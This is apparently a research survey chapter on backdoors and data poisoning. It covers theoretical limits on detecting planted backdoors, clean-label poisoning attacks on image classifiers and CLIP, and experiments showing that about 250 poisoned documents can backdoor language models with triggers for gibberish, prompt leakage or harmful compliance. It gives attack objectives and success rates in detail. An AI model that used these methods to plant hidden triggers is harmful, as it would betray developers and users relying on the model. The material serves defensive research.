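A defender might examine each input as it arrives instead of searching the model for backdoors, which can be hopeless. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, without training. The attacker first picks an honest function and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker picks a backdoored function that answers wrongly on the trigger and differs from the honest function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

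The defender can train new functions on random inputs, using the suspect function's answers as labels. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs, most of these training sets will contain none of them, and the functions trained on those sets will lack the backdoor. The defender rejects an input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. Given unlimited computing power, this works reliably when $\varepsilon$ is well below 1 divided by the VC dimension, and no defense works reliably otherwise.

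In Christiano and colleagues' proof, a rarer backdoor gives the defender a stronger guarantee, even though rarity makes the backdoor harder to catch with an accuracy test. Each fresh function can use about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. Consider a spam filter with a VC dimension of 10,000. If the backdoor affects one email in 100,000, the defender can use 20,000 emails, and the guaranteed error rate is a useless 50%. If it affects one email in 100 million, the defender can use 20 million emails, and the guaranteed error rate falls to 0.05%.

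With realistic computing power, the defender wins whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the kind of function involved. Defence can be easier than learning, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. There the defender only has to check whether the input leads down an unusually long chain. But the defender loses if the attacker may use any program of reasonable size. The proof of this assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

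These results all depend on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas a real attacker usually chooses it. Christiano and colleagues concede that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

A defender could also clean every model without first checking it for a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the defender picks a random $u$, runs the program to get $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then runs it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three calls fails is at most 45%, so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare. An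 attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because the defender never runs the program on that sum directly.

The trick also applies to models that predict a quantity that depends almost linearly on the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates from the model's predictions there, and takes the median over many repetitions. This needs no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features $n$. But it loses a lot of accuracy. To get predictions within $\delta$ of the truth, the original model must usually be within $\delta/(20n)$ of it. With 10,000 features, a prediction within 0.1 of the truth requires a model within 0.0000005.

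Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that a language model's task has this kind of structure. The proofs assume an attacker who can control the model completely but not the true relation between inputs and answers. A data contributor doesn't control that relation either, but it can misrepresent it in the pooled data. A party whose method needs clean samples should therefore take them from its own records.

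The 2022 paper proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting a whole neighbourhood of inputs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that poisoned data is enough to do so.

### From the model to the contributor's data

None of the constructions needs altered training data. Goldwasser and colleagues considered data poisoning but thought it would probably fail to meet their standard, because spectral tests, which look for unusual patterns in a model's internal responses to its training examples, had detected poisoned data before. They were guessing from the attacks and defences of the time and did not prove this.

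In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. If every email that mentions a heron is labelled "not spam", nobody could tell from the data alone whether a bulk advertiser arranged this or birdwatchers don't send spam. More computing power would not help, because the difference lies in how the data came about. Khaddaj and colleagues then derive a detector that works if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which gives an attacker who knows of this assumption a reason to plant a weaker one.

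When the training algorithm is public and its seed is fixed, anyone who has all the data can compute the weights, so examining them reveals nothing new. If no efficient test can distinguish a party's poisoned contribution from an honest one, none can distinguish the resulting models either. For parties who can read each other's data, undetectability therefore depends on whether the contribution looks honest, while parties who can't read it can examine only the model.

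Proving whether a backdoor can be hidden requires knowing what honest data would have looked like. Mathematicians can specify the honest distribution exactly for a random matrix, but nobody can specify it for the 65 million documents that one firm would have contributed if it had been honest.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Suppose the bulk advertiser wants a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. It ends each advertisement with a short code computed from the rest of the email using a secret key, and it wants the filter to let through any advertisement with a valid code. The advertiser could then keep producing new triggers, and blocking one would not help the other parties block the next. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through labels can't install a rule like this.

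Let $V$ be the trigger rule, with $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. In label-only poisoning, the only thing in the whole training process that depends on $V$ is a set of examples

$$S=\{(x_1,V(x_1)),\ \dots,\ (x_{m},V(x_{m}))\}$$

The attacker draws the inputs $x_i$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and the backdoor must work on new inputs from the same $\mathcal D$. Each input's label determines whether the training set pairs it with the attacker's chosen response or a normal one. The attacker may choose $\mathcal D$ based on the rule, for example so that half the emails carry valid codes. The model's design, settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$. Kaneko also allows data that anyone could compute from such examples, such as the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to train chatbots.

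The installation succeeds if the model misbehaves on at least a share $1-\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Kaneko assumes there is an efficient check $B(M,x)$ that returns 1 exactly when model $M$ misbehaves on input $x$.

The central lemma is that a procedure which installs a rule is also an algorithm for learning that rule. To prove it, define

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

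In words, train a model on the labelled examples, give it a new input and see whether it misbehaves. Both steps are efficient, and the only information about $V$ that goes in is the labelled examples, so $h_S$ is the output of an ordinary learning algorithm. Its error rate is

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

If half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and fires on 1% of the others, $h_S$ is wrong 5.5% of the time.

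Poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, because a successful installation would be such an algorithm. If poisoning can install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain a copy. Using a code doesn't help the advertiser, because a good code looks random without the key, and gradient training uses only the emails and labels. Putting the key in the input doesn't help either, since a defender who inspects the inputs can read it.

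The result suits a joint project in one respect, since Kaneko's defender has to know the training procedure, which everyone does when the algorithm is public. But being able to copy the rule is less useful than it seems to a defender who already has the finished model. If the defender can recognise the misbehaviour, running the model on an input already shows whether the rule applies to it. The restriction on the attacker is the stronger half of the result because it holds whatever the defender has.

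### Tests on language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, took the remainder after division by 1,024, and counted the input as a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the learnable version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0, so an input was a trigger if the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Learning this version is a small case of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers use because they believe it is hard.

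The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, using mostly ordinary training data. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on an equal number of labelled examples to judge, yes or no, whether an input was a trigger. Both scores below are accuracies on new inputs, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the four models.

| Triggers in training | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
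|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and defender improved together on the learnable rule, and neither succeeded on the hard one. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect a rule from reconstruction. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples because they had memorised many of the labels, but they learned nothing that carried over to new inputs.

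Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security. Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient training on rules of this kind, so the experiment tests the learner that attackers actually use, not cleverer algorithms. Even on the learnable rule, gradient training uses far more data than necessary. There are only 16 positions to consider, and each wrong one has an even chance of contradicting any given example, so a short program that checked every position would usually find the right one from about ten examples. The language models needed thousands. A defender who guesses the form of the rule may therefore need far less data than the attacker did.

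Kaneko also tested three published attacks, giving both sides 10,000 triggers. The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words. The designers of these attacks meant them to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules hard to learn from labelled examples.

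### Getting the labelled triggers

In these tests, the experimenter gave the defender correctly labelled triggers. A real defender has to find them, for example by trigger inversion, which means searching for inputs that make a suspect model misbehave, usually by following the model's gradients. Kaneko tried an existing method, Piccolo, on rules that required 1 to 10 particular strings to appear in the same input. The defender used Piccolo's results to construct likely triggers, mixed them with ordinary text, and labelled every input by whether the backdoored model gave the hostile reply.

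With perfect labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker at every level of complexity. The medians were equal or one step apart on a scale from 30 to 10,000 examples, where each step roughly tripled the number. With labels from Piccolo, the defender did equally well for rules with one or two strings and needed about one step more for three to eight. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most runs failed. Kaneko attributes the need for more examples to finding triggers, because the defender's learning method was the same with both kinds of labels.

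Kaneko also specified which hostile reply Piccolo should search for, information that an auditor of an unknown model would lack. An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty doesn't know what the model would do, and may not recognise the behaviour when it appears. The check $B$ in the theorem has the same problem, since it is trivial for a fixed reply but may be infeasible for a subtle security flaw in a thousand lines of code.

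### What a data-only attacker could still do

Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing a rule from representative triggers, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. For example, a handful of labelled triggers would be enough to learn a rule that fires when the input contains one particular random string of 20 letters. But a tester who tried a billion strings a second for a century would have about one chance in six billion of hitting that string, assuming that the model responds only to an exact match. The other parties' best hope would be the weights, which they might use to narrow the search, or the data. The poisoned examples are labelled triggers and sit in the shared training set, but nobody has marked them as poisoned.

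Someone who can recognise triggers can't necessarily produce them. With some signature schemes, anyone can work out the public key from a few signed messages and then check all later signatures, but still can't forge one. A rule based on such a scheme is learnable, so the theorem doesn't rule out a backdoor whose triggers everyone can recognise but only the attacker can make. Gradient training would probably fail to learn the checking procedure from examples, as it failed on the hard rule. Reconstructing a rule also doesn't remove it from the model, although the parties could use their copy to block triggered inputs.

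The definition of label-only poisoning also leaves out much of what a contributor can do. It requires the training inputs to resemble the triggers that the attacker will use later, so it excludes the birdwatchers' letters, which do not resemble the advertisements that the firm sends. It also excludes attackers who train with a stronger or weaker trigger than they later use, as in Flynn and colleagues' analysis, and attackers who optimise each training input against a secret, as many attacks with correctly labelled poison do. Kaneko excludes these optimised inputs explicitly because they can carry information about the secret that the labels don't.

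With a language model, an attacker could also try to teach the rule through documents that describe the secret calculation, give the key, or work through examples step by step. For the hard rule above, a worked example would show each number beside the result of multiplying it by its secret weight. Anyone could then read off the weights, and a model might learn them far more easily than from yes-or-no labels. But the secret would then be in the training data in readable form. This is a serious risk for the attacker if the other parties can search the data, and a much smaller one if confidentiality rules stop them.

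No theorem could rule out hidden backdoors for every public training algorithm, because an algorithm could fill its fixed first layer with the random noise in one party's photographs. That party could choose the noise as Bogdanov and colleagues' attacker chooses the matrix $A$, and submit data that is almost indistinguishable from honest data even to a tester with unlimited computing power. No sensible project would train this way, but the example shows that the inputs can sometimes serve the same purpose as the seed. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack gets cryptographic hardness from its inputs. For ordinary training on text or images, nobody has proved whether a contributor can plant an undetectable backdoor.

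## Experiments on image models with correctly labelled poison

Kaneko's theorem does not cover tailored, correctly labelled poison. The best-known experiments with this kind of poison are on image classifiers, because an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without changing what a person sees in it.

Attackers have a good reason to keep the labels correct, because wrong labels can expose the poison. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 images with a trigger and a wrong label among the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by how badly each image fitted its label. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst, and their labels were plainly wrong.

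Using correct labels without changing anything else makes the attack much weaker, because the model can classify the poisoned images correctly without the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even when they poisoned a quarter of the class.

### Feature collision

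The first widely known clean-label attack on neural networks used no trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made a model misclassify one target image without altering that image. This amounts to a backdoor that only that image can set off.

An image classifier's early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws a boundary between the classes in the space of those features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain fish a dog. It starts from a photograph $b$ of a dog and searches for a poisoned image

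$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\|x-b\|^2$$

where $t$ is the photograph of the fish, $f$ computes the features, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the features of $p$ towards those of the fish, and the second keeps $p$ looking like the dog. Anyone who labels $p$ will call it a dog, correctly. Training then shifts the boundary to put $p$ on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

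Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They retrained only its last layer, using 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish, one of which (0.06%) was poisoned. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average. The task was easy for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, enough to fit every training image, even unusual ones.

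A single poisoned image failed when all the layers could change. Training adjusted the early layers until the poisoned dog had the features of other dogs, while the target's features stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using 50 poisoned images, about 0.1% of CIFAR-10, each with a faint overlay of the target. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes. In both experiments the attacker knew the network and its initial weights but not the other training data. A contributor would have the same knowledge if the parties agreed to fine-tune a published model, but not if they started from random weights.

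### Making the picture hard to learn

Tsipras and colleagues went back to triggers and looked for a way to make the model depend on them. If it ignores the trigger because the rest of the picture is informative enough, the attacker can make the rest less informative. The attacker takes an image $x$ of a bird and alters it slightly to

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x', \text{bird})$$

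where $L$ measures the error of a separate classifier that the attacker has already trained, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. A person still sees a bird, but a model finds the image hard to recognise as one. The attacker then adds the trigger and leaves the label as "bird". The trigger is now the easiest way for the model to get the answer right, and later the same trigger on a picture of a truck makes the model answer "bird".

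To check that this was why the attack worked, Tsipras and colleagues tracked the model's error on the poisoned images during training. The error was low with the trigger present but stayed high to the end of training when they removed the trigger from the same images, so the model had learned the trigger and very little about those birds. Adding a little random noise to the images also helped the attack, but a lot of noise hurt it. Their explanation is that a model can learn a weak link to the trigger from an image with almost no content, which the features of a real truck then outweigh.

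With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate was above 50% for half the classes. A fainter trigger needed about 300 images, or 0.6%. The attacker could still use the full-strength trigger on the finished model, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's design and training procedure and had access to similar data. A weaker attacker, working from a different data set and network design, did worse but still beat the naive method.

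### Gradient matching

Ideally an attacker would optimise the poison directly for its effect on the finished model, but then every small adjustment would require a new training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated this by simulating a few training steps ahead, and was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the computation it required at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data, and proposed a method that needed much less.

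Training uses the gradient of the model's error, which records how the error would change with each weight, and moves the weights the opposite way. If the attacker could insert the target image with a wrong label, its gradient would push the weights towards the mistake. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but it can alter correctly labelled images until they push the weights in nearly the same direction. It does this by minimising

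$$\mathcal B = 1-\frac{\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(x^t,y^{\mathrm{adv}}),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i)\right\rangle}{\left\|\nabla_\theta L(x^t,y^{\mathrm{adv}})\right\|\ \left\|\sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i)\right\|}$$

Here $x^t$ is the target and $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the wrong label. The attacker controls the images $x_i$, which have correct labels $y_i$, and makes small changes $\Delta_i$ to their pixels. The weights $\theta$ come from a network the attacker has trained on clean data or downloaded. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When $\mathcal B$ is small, a model that learns from the correctly labelled images also learns to give the target the wrong label.

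The reason is that a training step of size $\alpha$ changes the attacker's error $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the model's error on the target with the wrong label, by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{train}}\|\cos\gamma$$

where $L_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the ordinary training error and $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle stays below 90 degrees and the steps are small, every step brings the model closer to the mistake. The attacker matches the gradients at only one setting of the weights, so nothing guarantees that they stay aligned as the weights change. In Geiping and colleagues' measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network and turned negative in a clean one.

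On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18 with 500 altered images (1%) and no pixel changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8. Preparing the ImageNet poison took under four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for *MetaPoison*. The attacker knew the network's design but not its starting weights, the order of the data or the random crops applied during training.

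Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, turned gradient matching into a true backdoor. They replaced the single target with an average over many images of one class, each carrying a trigger patch $p$:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb E_{x}\left[L(x+p,\ y_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the class that the attacker wants the model to output. The patch never appears in the training data, so an auditor who searches the data for a repeated pattern won't find it. On CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 25%, 100 gave 50% and 500 gave 85%. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave 44%. These figures are for an attacker who knows the network's design but not the seed.

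### A few dozen photographs

Most of these attacks start with an arbitrary trigger or target and then try to make the model learn it. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) optimises the trigger instead. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public images from a related task, adjusts it with examples of the class the trigger should produce, and then searches for one faint pattern that makes all those examples look even more typical of the class. A model trained on the poisoned data readily learns this pattern as a sign of the class. To activate the backdoor in the finished model, the attacker adds the pattern at three times the strength, so that it outweighs the rest of the picture.

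The attack needed very little poison:

| Data set | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | 0.05% | 86% |
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% |

With the same 25 images on CIFAR-10, none of the earlier clean-label attacks that Zeng and colleagues tested exceeded 6%. They explicitly assumed a data set pooled from many sources, in which the attacker has examples of its chosen class but no data from the other classes, which is close to a contributor's position.

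Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, also did without the stand-in model. They compute the trigger from a formula that uses no training data. Their attack had a success rate of 96% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, and over 83% on IN-100, a larger image set, with a poison rate of 0.4%. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes clean-label attacks on models that recognise actions in video, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) covers attacks on training sets that mix photographs with AI-generated images.

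Clean-label backdoors, which use correctly labelled poison, are weaker than dirty-label ones when both use the same trigger. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with 25 images, a simple patch worked 88% of the time with wrong labels and 2.6% of the time with correct ones. But their optimised trigger with correct labels beat the simple patch with wrong ones, so keeping the labels correct may not weaken the attack if the trigger is carefully designed. *HalluProbe* (2026), which proposes a backdoor detector for models that handle both images and text, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones, though stealthier.

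### Success rates in other people's hands

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that published success rates depended heavily on convenient test conditions. They reproduced four attacks under close to their original settings, with success rates of 69% to 92%, and then changed one condition at a time. With a more common training method and random crops and flips of the images, the success rate of the feature collision attack fell from 92% to 51%. Mirroring the target photograph cut it to 7%. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly distorted.

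They also built a common benchmark. Its test of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 allowed 500 poisoned images, with pixel changes of at most 8, and averaged results over 100 random choices of classes and images. Feature collision succeeded 1.3% of the time, the label-consistent attack 1%, and gradient matching 26%.

The low scores have more than one cause. Feature collision failed because it suits a network whose early layers barely change, and more information about the training run would not have made it work. When Geiping and colleagues tried its objective on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it scored 1.25%, compared with 90% for gradient matching, although the attacker knew the network's design in both cases.

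The limit on pixel changes also matters. When Souri and colleagues lowered theirs from 16 to 8, the success rate of *Sleeper Agent* fell from 85% to 37%. The limit probably weakened the label-consistent attack more, since the benchmark applied it to the trigger patch too. These limits represent the chance that somebody looks at the pictures. If confidentiality rules prevent the other parties from looking, a contributor can make larger changes or use wrong labels.

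Other failures came from details of the training that the attacker had not anticipated, and a public algorithm removes many of those surprises.

### What the attacker gains from a public algorithm

Several experiments compare attackers who knew some detail of the training with attackers who did not. The first row below comes from Geiping and colleagues, and the second from Souri and colleagues. The others come from Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests of Bullseye Polytope, which refines feature collision by surrounding the target with several poisoned images in feature space.

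| Attack and data set | What the attacker may know | Success if unknown | Success if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Use of random crops and flips | 32.5% | 91% |
| *Sleeper Agent*, CIFAR-10 | Network design | 29–32% | 73–75% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | Frozen pretrained network | 8.5% | 85% |
| Bullseye Polytope, TinyImageNet | Frozen pretrained network | 10.5% | 100% |

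Any published training code would include settings such as the crops and flips, which move or cut off parts of each image. These changes can ruin a carefully tuned pattern, but an attacker who knows about them can apply the same random changes while preparing the poison. Tsipras and colleagues found that crops and flips made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but with a copy in every corner, the attack worked better than it did without crops and flips.

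A contributor who knows the whole training procedure can also run it in advance. Souri and colleagues' attacker periodically retrains its own network on the poison prepared so far, then adjusts the poison to the result. This raised the success rate from 63% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 22% to 44% on ImageNet. The published figures average over random choices of classes, but success varied widely with the choice, from nearly all triggered images to very few. An attacker who is free to choose the classes can test several choices in private and submit only poison that worked.

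Rehearsal can also help against a published filter. A detector that looks for fine-grained patterns caught every image poisoned with Zeng and colleagues' original trigger, but only 59% after they restricted their search to smooth patterns. The smooth trigger still worked 90% of the time, but they used 400 poisoned images for that test instead of 25, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 2.4 percentage points.

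If the parties draw the random seed after everyone has committed their data, a contributor cannot learn it by rehearsing the training run. That would not have stopped the gradient-matching attacks, because the researchers tested them on networks with new random starting weights. The other parties' data is a bigger unknown. Geiping et al. and Souri et al. prepared their poison with networks trained on clean versions of the victim's own data set, which a contributor would not have. Their success rates may therefore overstate how well the attacks would work in a joint project. A contributor would have to use stand-in data, as Zeng et al. did.

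An attacker can also do fairly well without knowing the algorithm. Souri and colleagues prepared poison against several network designs at once, and it worked 54% of the time on designs they had left out. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models by a procedure customers cannot see. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction for the target in one run out of five, and among its top five predictions in every run.

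For the strongest attacks, knowing the victim's network design may not help the attacker. Zeng and colleagues tried three network designs for the attacker's stand-in model and the same three for the victim's, in all nine combinations. The attack's success rate averaged 95% when the designs matched and 97% when they differed. Yang and colleagues' formula works without a stand-in model. Keeping the algorithm secret would hinder the older attacks much more than these, and it would prevent the parties from checking the training run.

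### Models trained on images and captions

Many image models learn from captions on the web instead of from fixed labels. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. Their poison is not clean-label, because the attacker pairs images with captions that describe something else. But web captions are often wrong or irrelevant, and nobody reviews millions of them by hand.

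To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts a small patch on assorted images and gives them varied captions that all mention the same thing, such as basketball. If the images all had the same caption, the model could fit the poison by changing how it represents that caption, without changing how it represents the images. With many captions, changing how it represents the patch is simpler. In the poisoned models, two images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two random images.

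Carlini and Terzis used a data set of 3 million captioned images. Poisoning 300 of them, or 0.01%, gave a backdoor that worked about 50% of the time. With only three poisoned pairs, attempts to make the model misclassify a single chosen image succeeded 40% of the time. None of the poisoned models was measurably less accurate. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews later work on this type of training and still describes it as vulnerable.

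The amount of clean data made little difference. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million, a sixtyfold change in the poison rate. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed strong up to about a million examples and then weakened. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked at 5 million and always worked at 30 million, which fits Manoj and Blum's idea that backdoors use spare capacity. Carlini and Terzis could test only models and data sets smaller than their main ones, because each full training run took about 100 hours of graphics-processor time and they needed several runs for every setting.

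## Experiments on how many poisoned documents a language model needs

In Carlini and Terzis's experiments on images and captions, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Researchers working on language models nevertheless began by measuring poison as a percentage. The difference matters for text because the training sets are so large. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the data has to write more as models and their training sets grow, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger training set only makes the poisoned documents harder to find.

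### Poison as a percentage

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant, first by imitating example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then often by training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test whether poison in the pre-training text alone can outlast this process. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% came from the attacker. The poisoned documents were imitation chats that showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. In three of the four attacks, a trigger in the user's message set off that behaviour, which was producing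 gibberish, repeating the model's own prompt (which may contain confidential instructions), or complying with a harmful request. The fourth attack had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour certain products or false facts in every conversation.

After clean post-training, the gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts. The prompt-repeating and belief attacks also had measurable effects, but the harmful-compliance attack did not make the models less safe. Its trigger still changed their answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

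The gibberish attack also clearly survived at smaller doses, down to 0.001% of the training data. Because every model had the same amount of training data, 0.001% always meant about a million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack's survival depended on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned tokens.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by giving larger models more data while keeping the number fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

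Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the target behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests, can only be measured after post-training.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

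$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability assigned to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50.

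The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The last column below gives approximate values at or near the end of training. They come from the curves that Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, published with it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
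| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poison rate falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the backdoor does not get weaker. If anything, it was weakest in the smallest model. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after the models had seen between 110 and 190 of them, which would explain why 100 were too few.

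The bottom row matches the running example of four parties and 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00065% of one party's share. During training, about a billion clean tokens separate one poisoned document from the next, on average.

This result agrees fairly well with Zhang and colleagues' when the poison is measured in tokens. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with a million tokens but not with 100,000, while Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 and failed with about 170,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed in length and Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

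The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning may be more feasible than people believed, since almost anyone can publish text that ends up in training data. Anthropic is less worried about the number of poisoned documents needed. It argues that the main obstacle for attackers was always getting their text into the training set, because an attacker with one guaranteed web page could make that page longer. That obstacle hinders strangers on the web, but not someone who contributes training data.

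### Order and density

To find out what else affects the number of poisoned documents needed, Souly and colleagues resumed the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its code and intermediate versions. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

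The researchers also inserted batches made up entirely of poisoned documents after about a quarter, half and nearly all of the original training. The backdoor was strong after four such batches in every case, so the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference.

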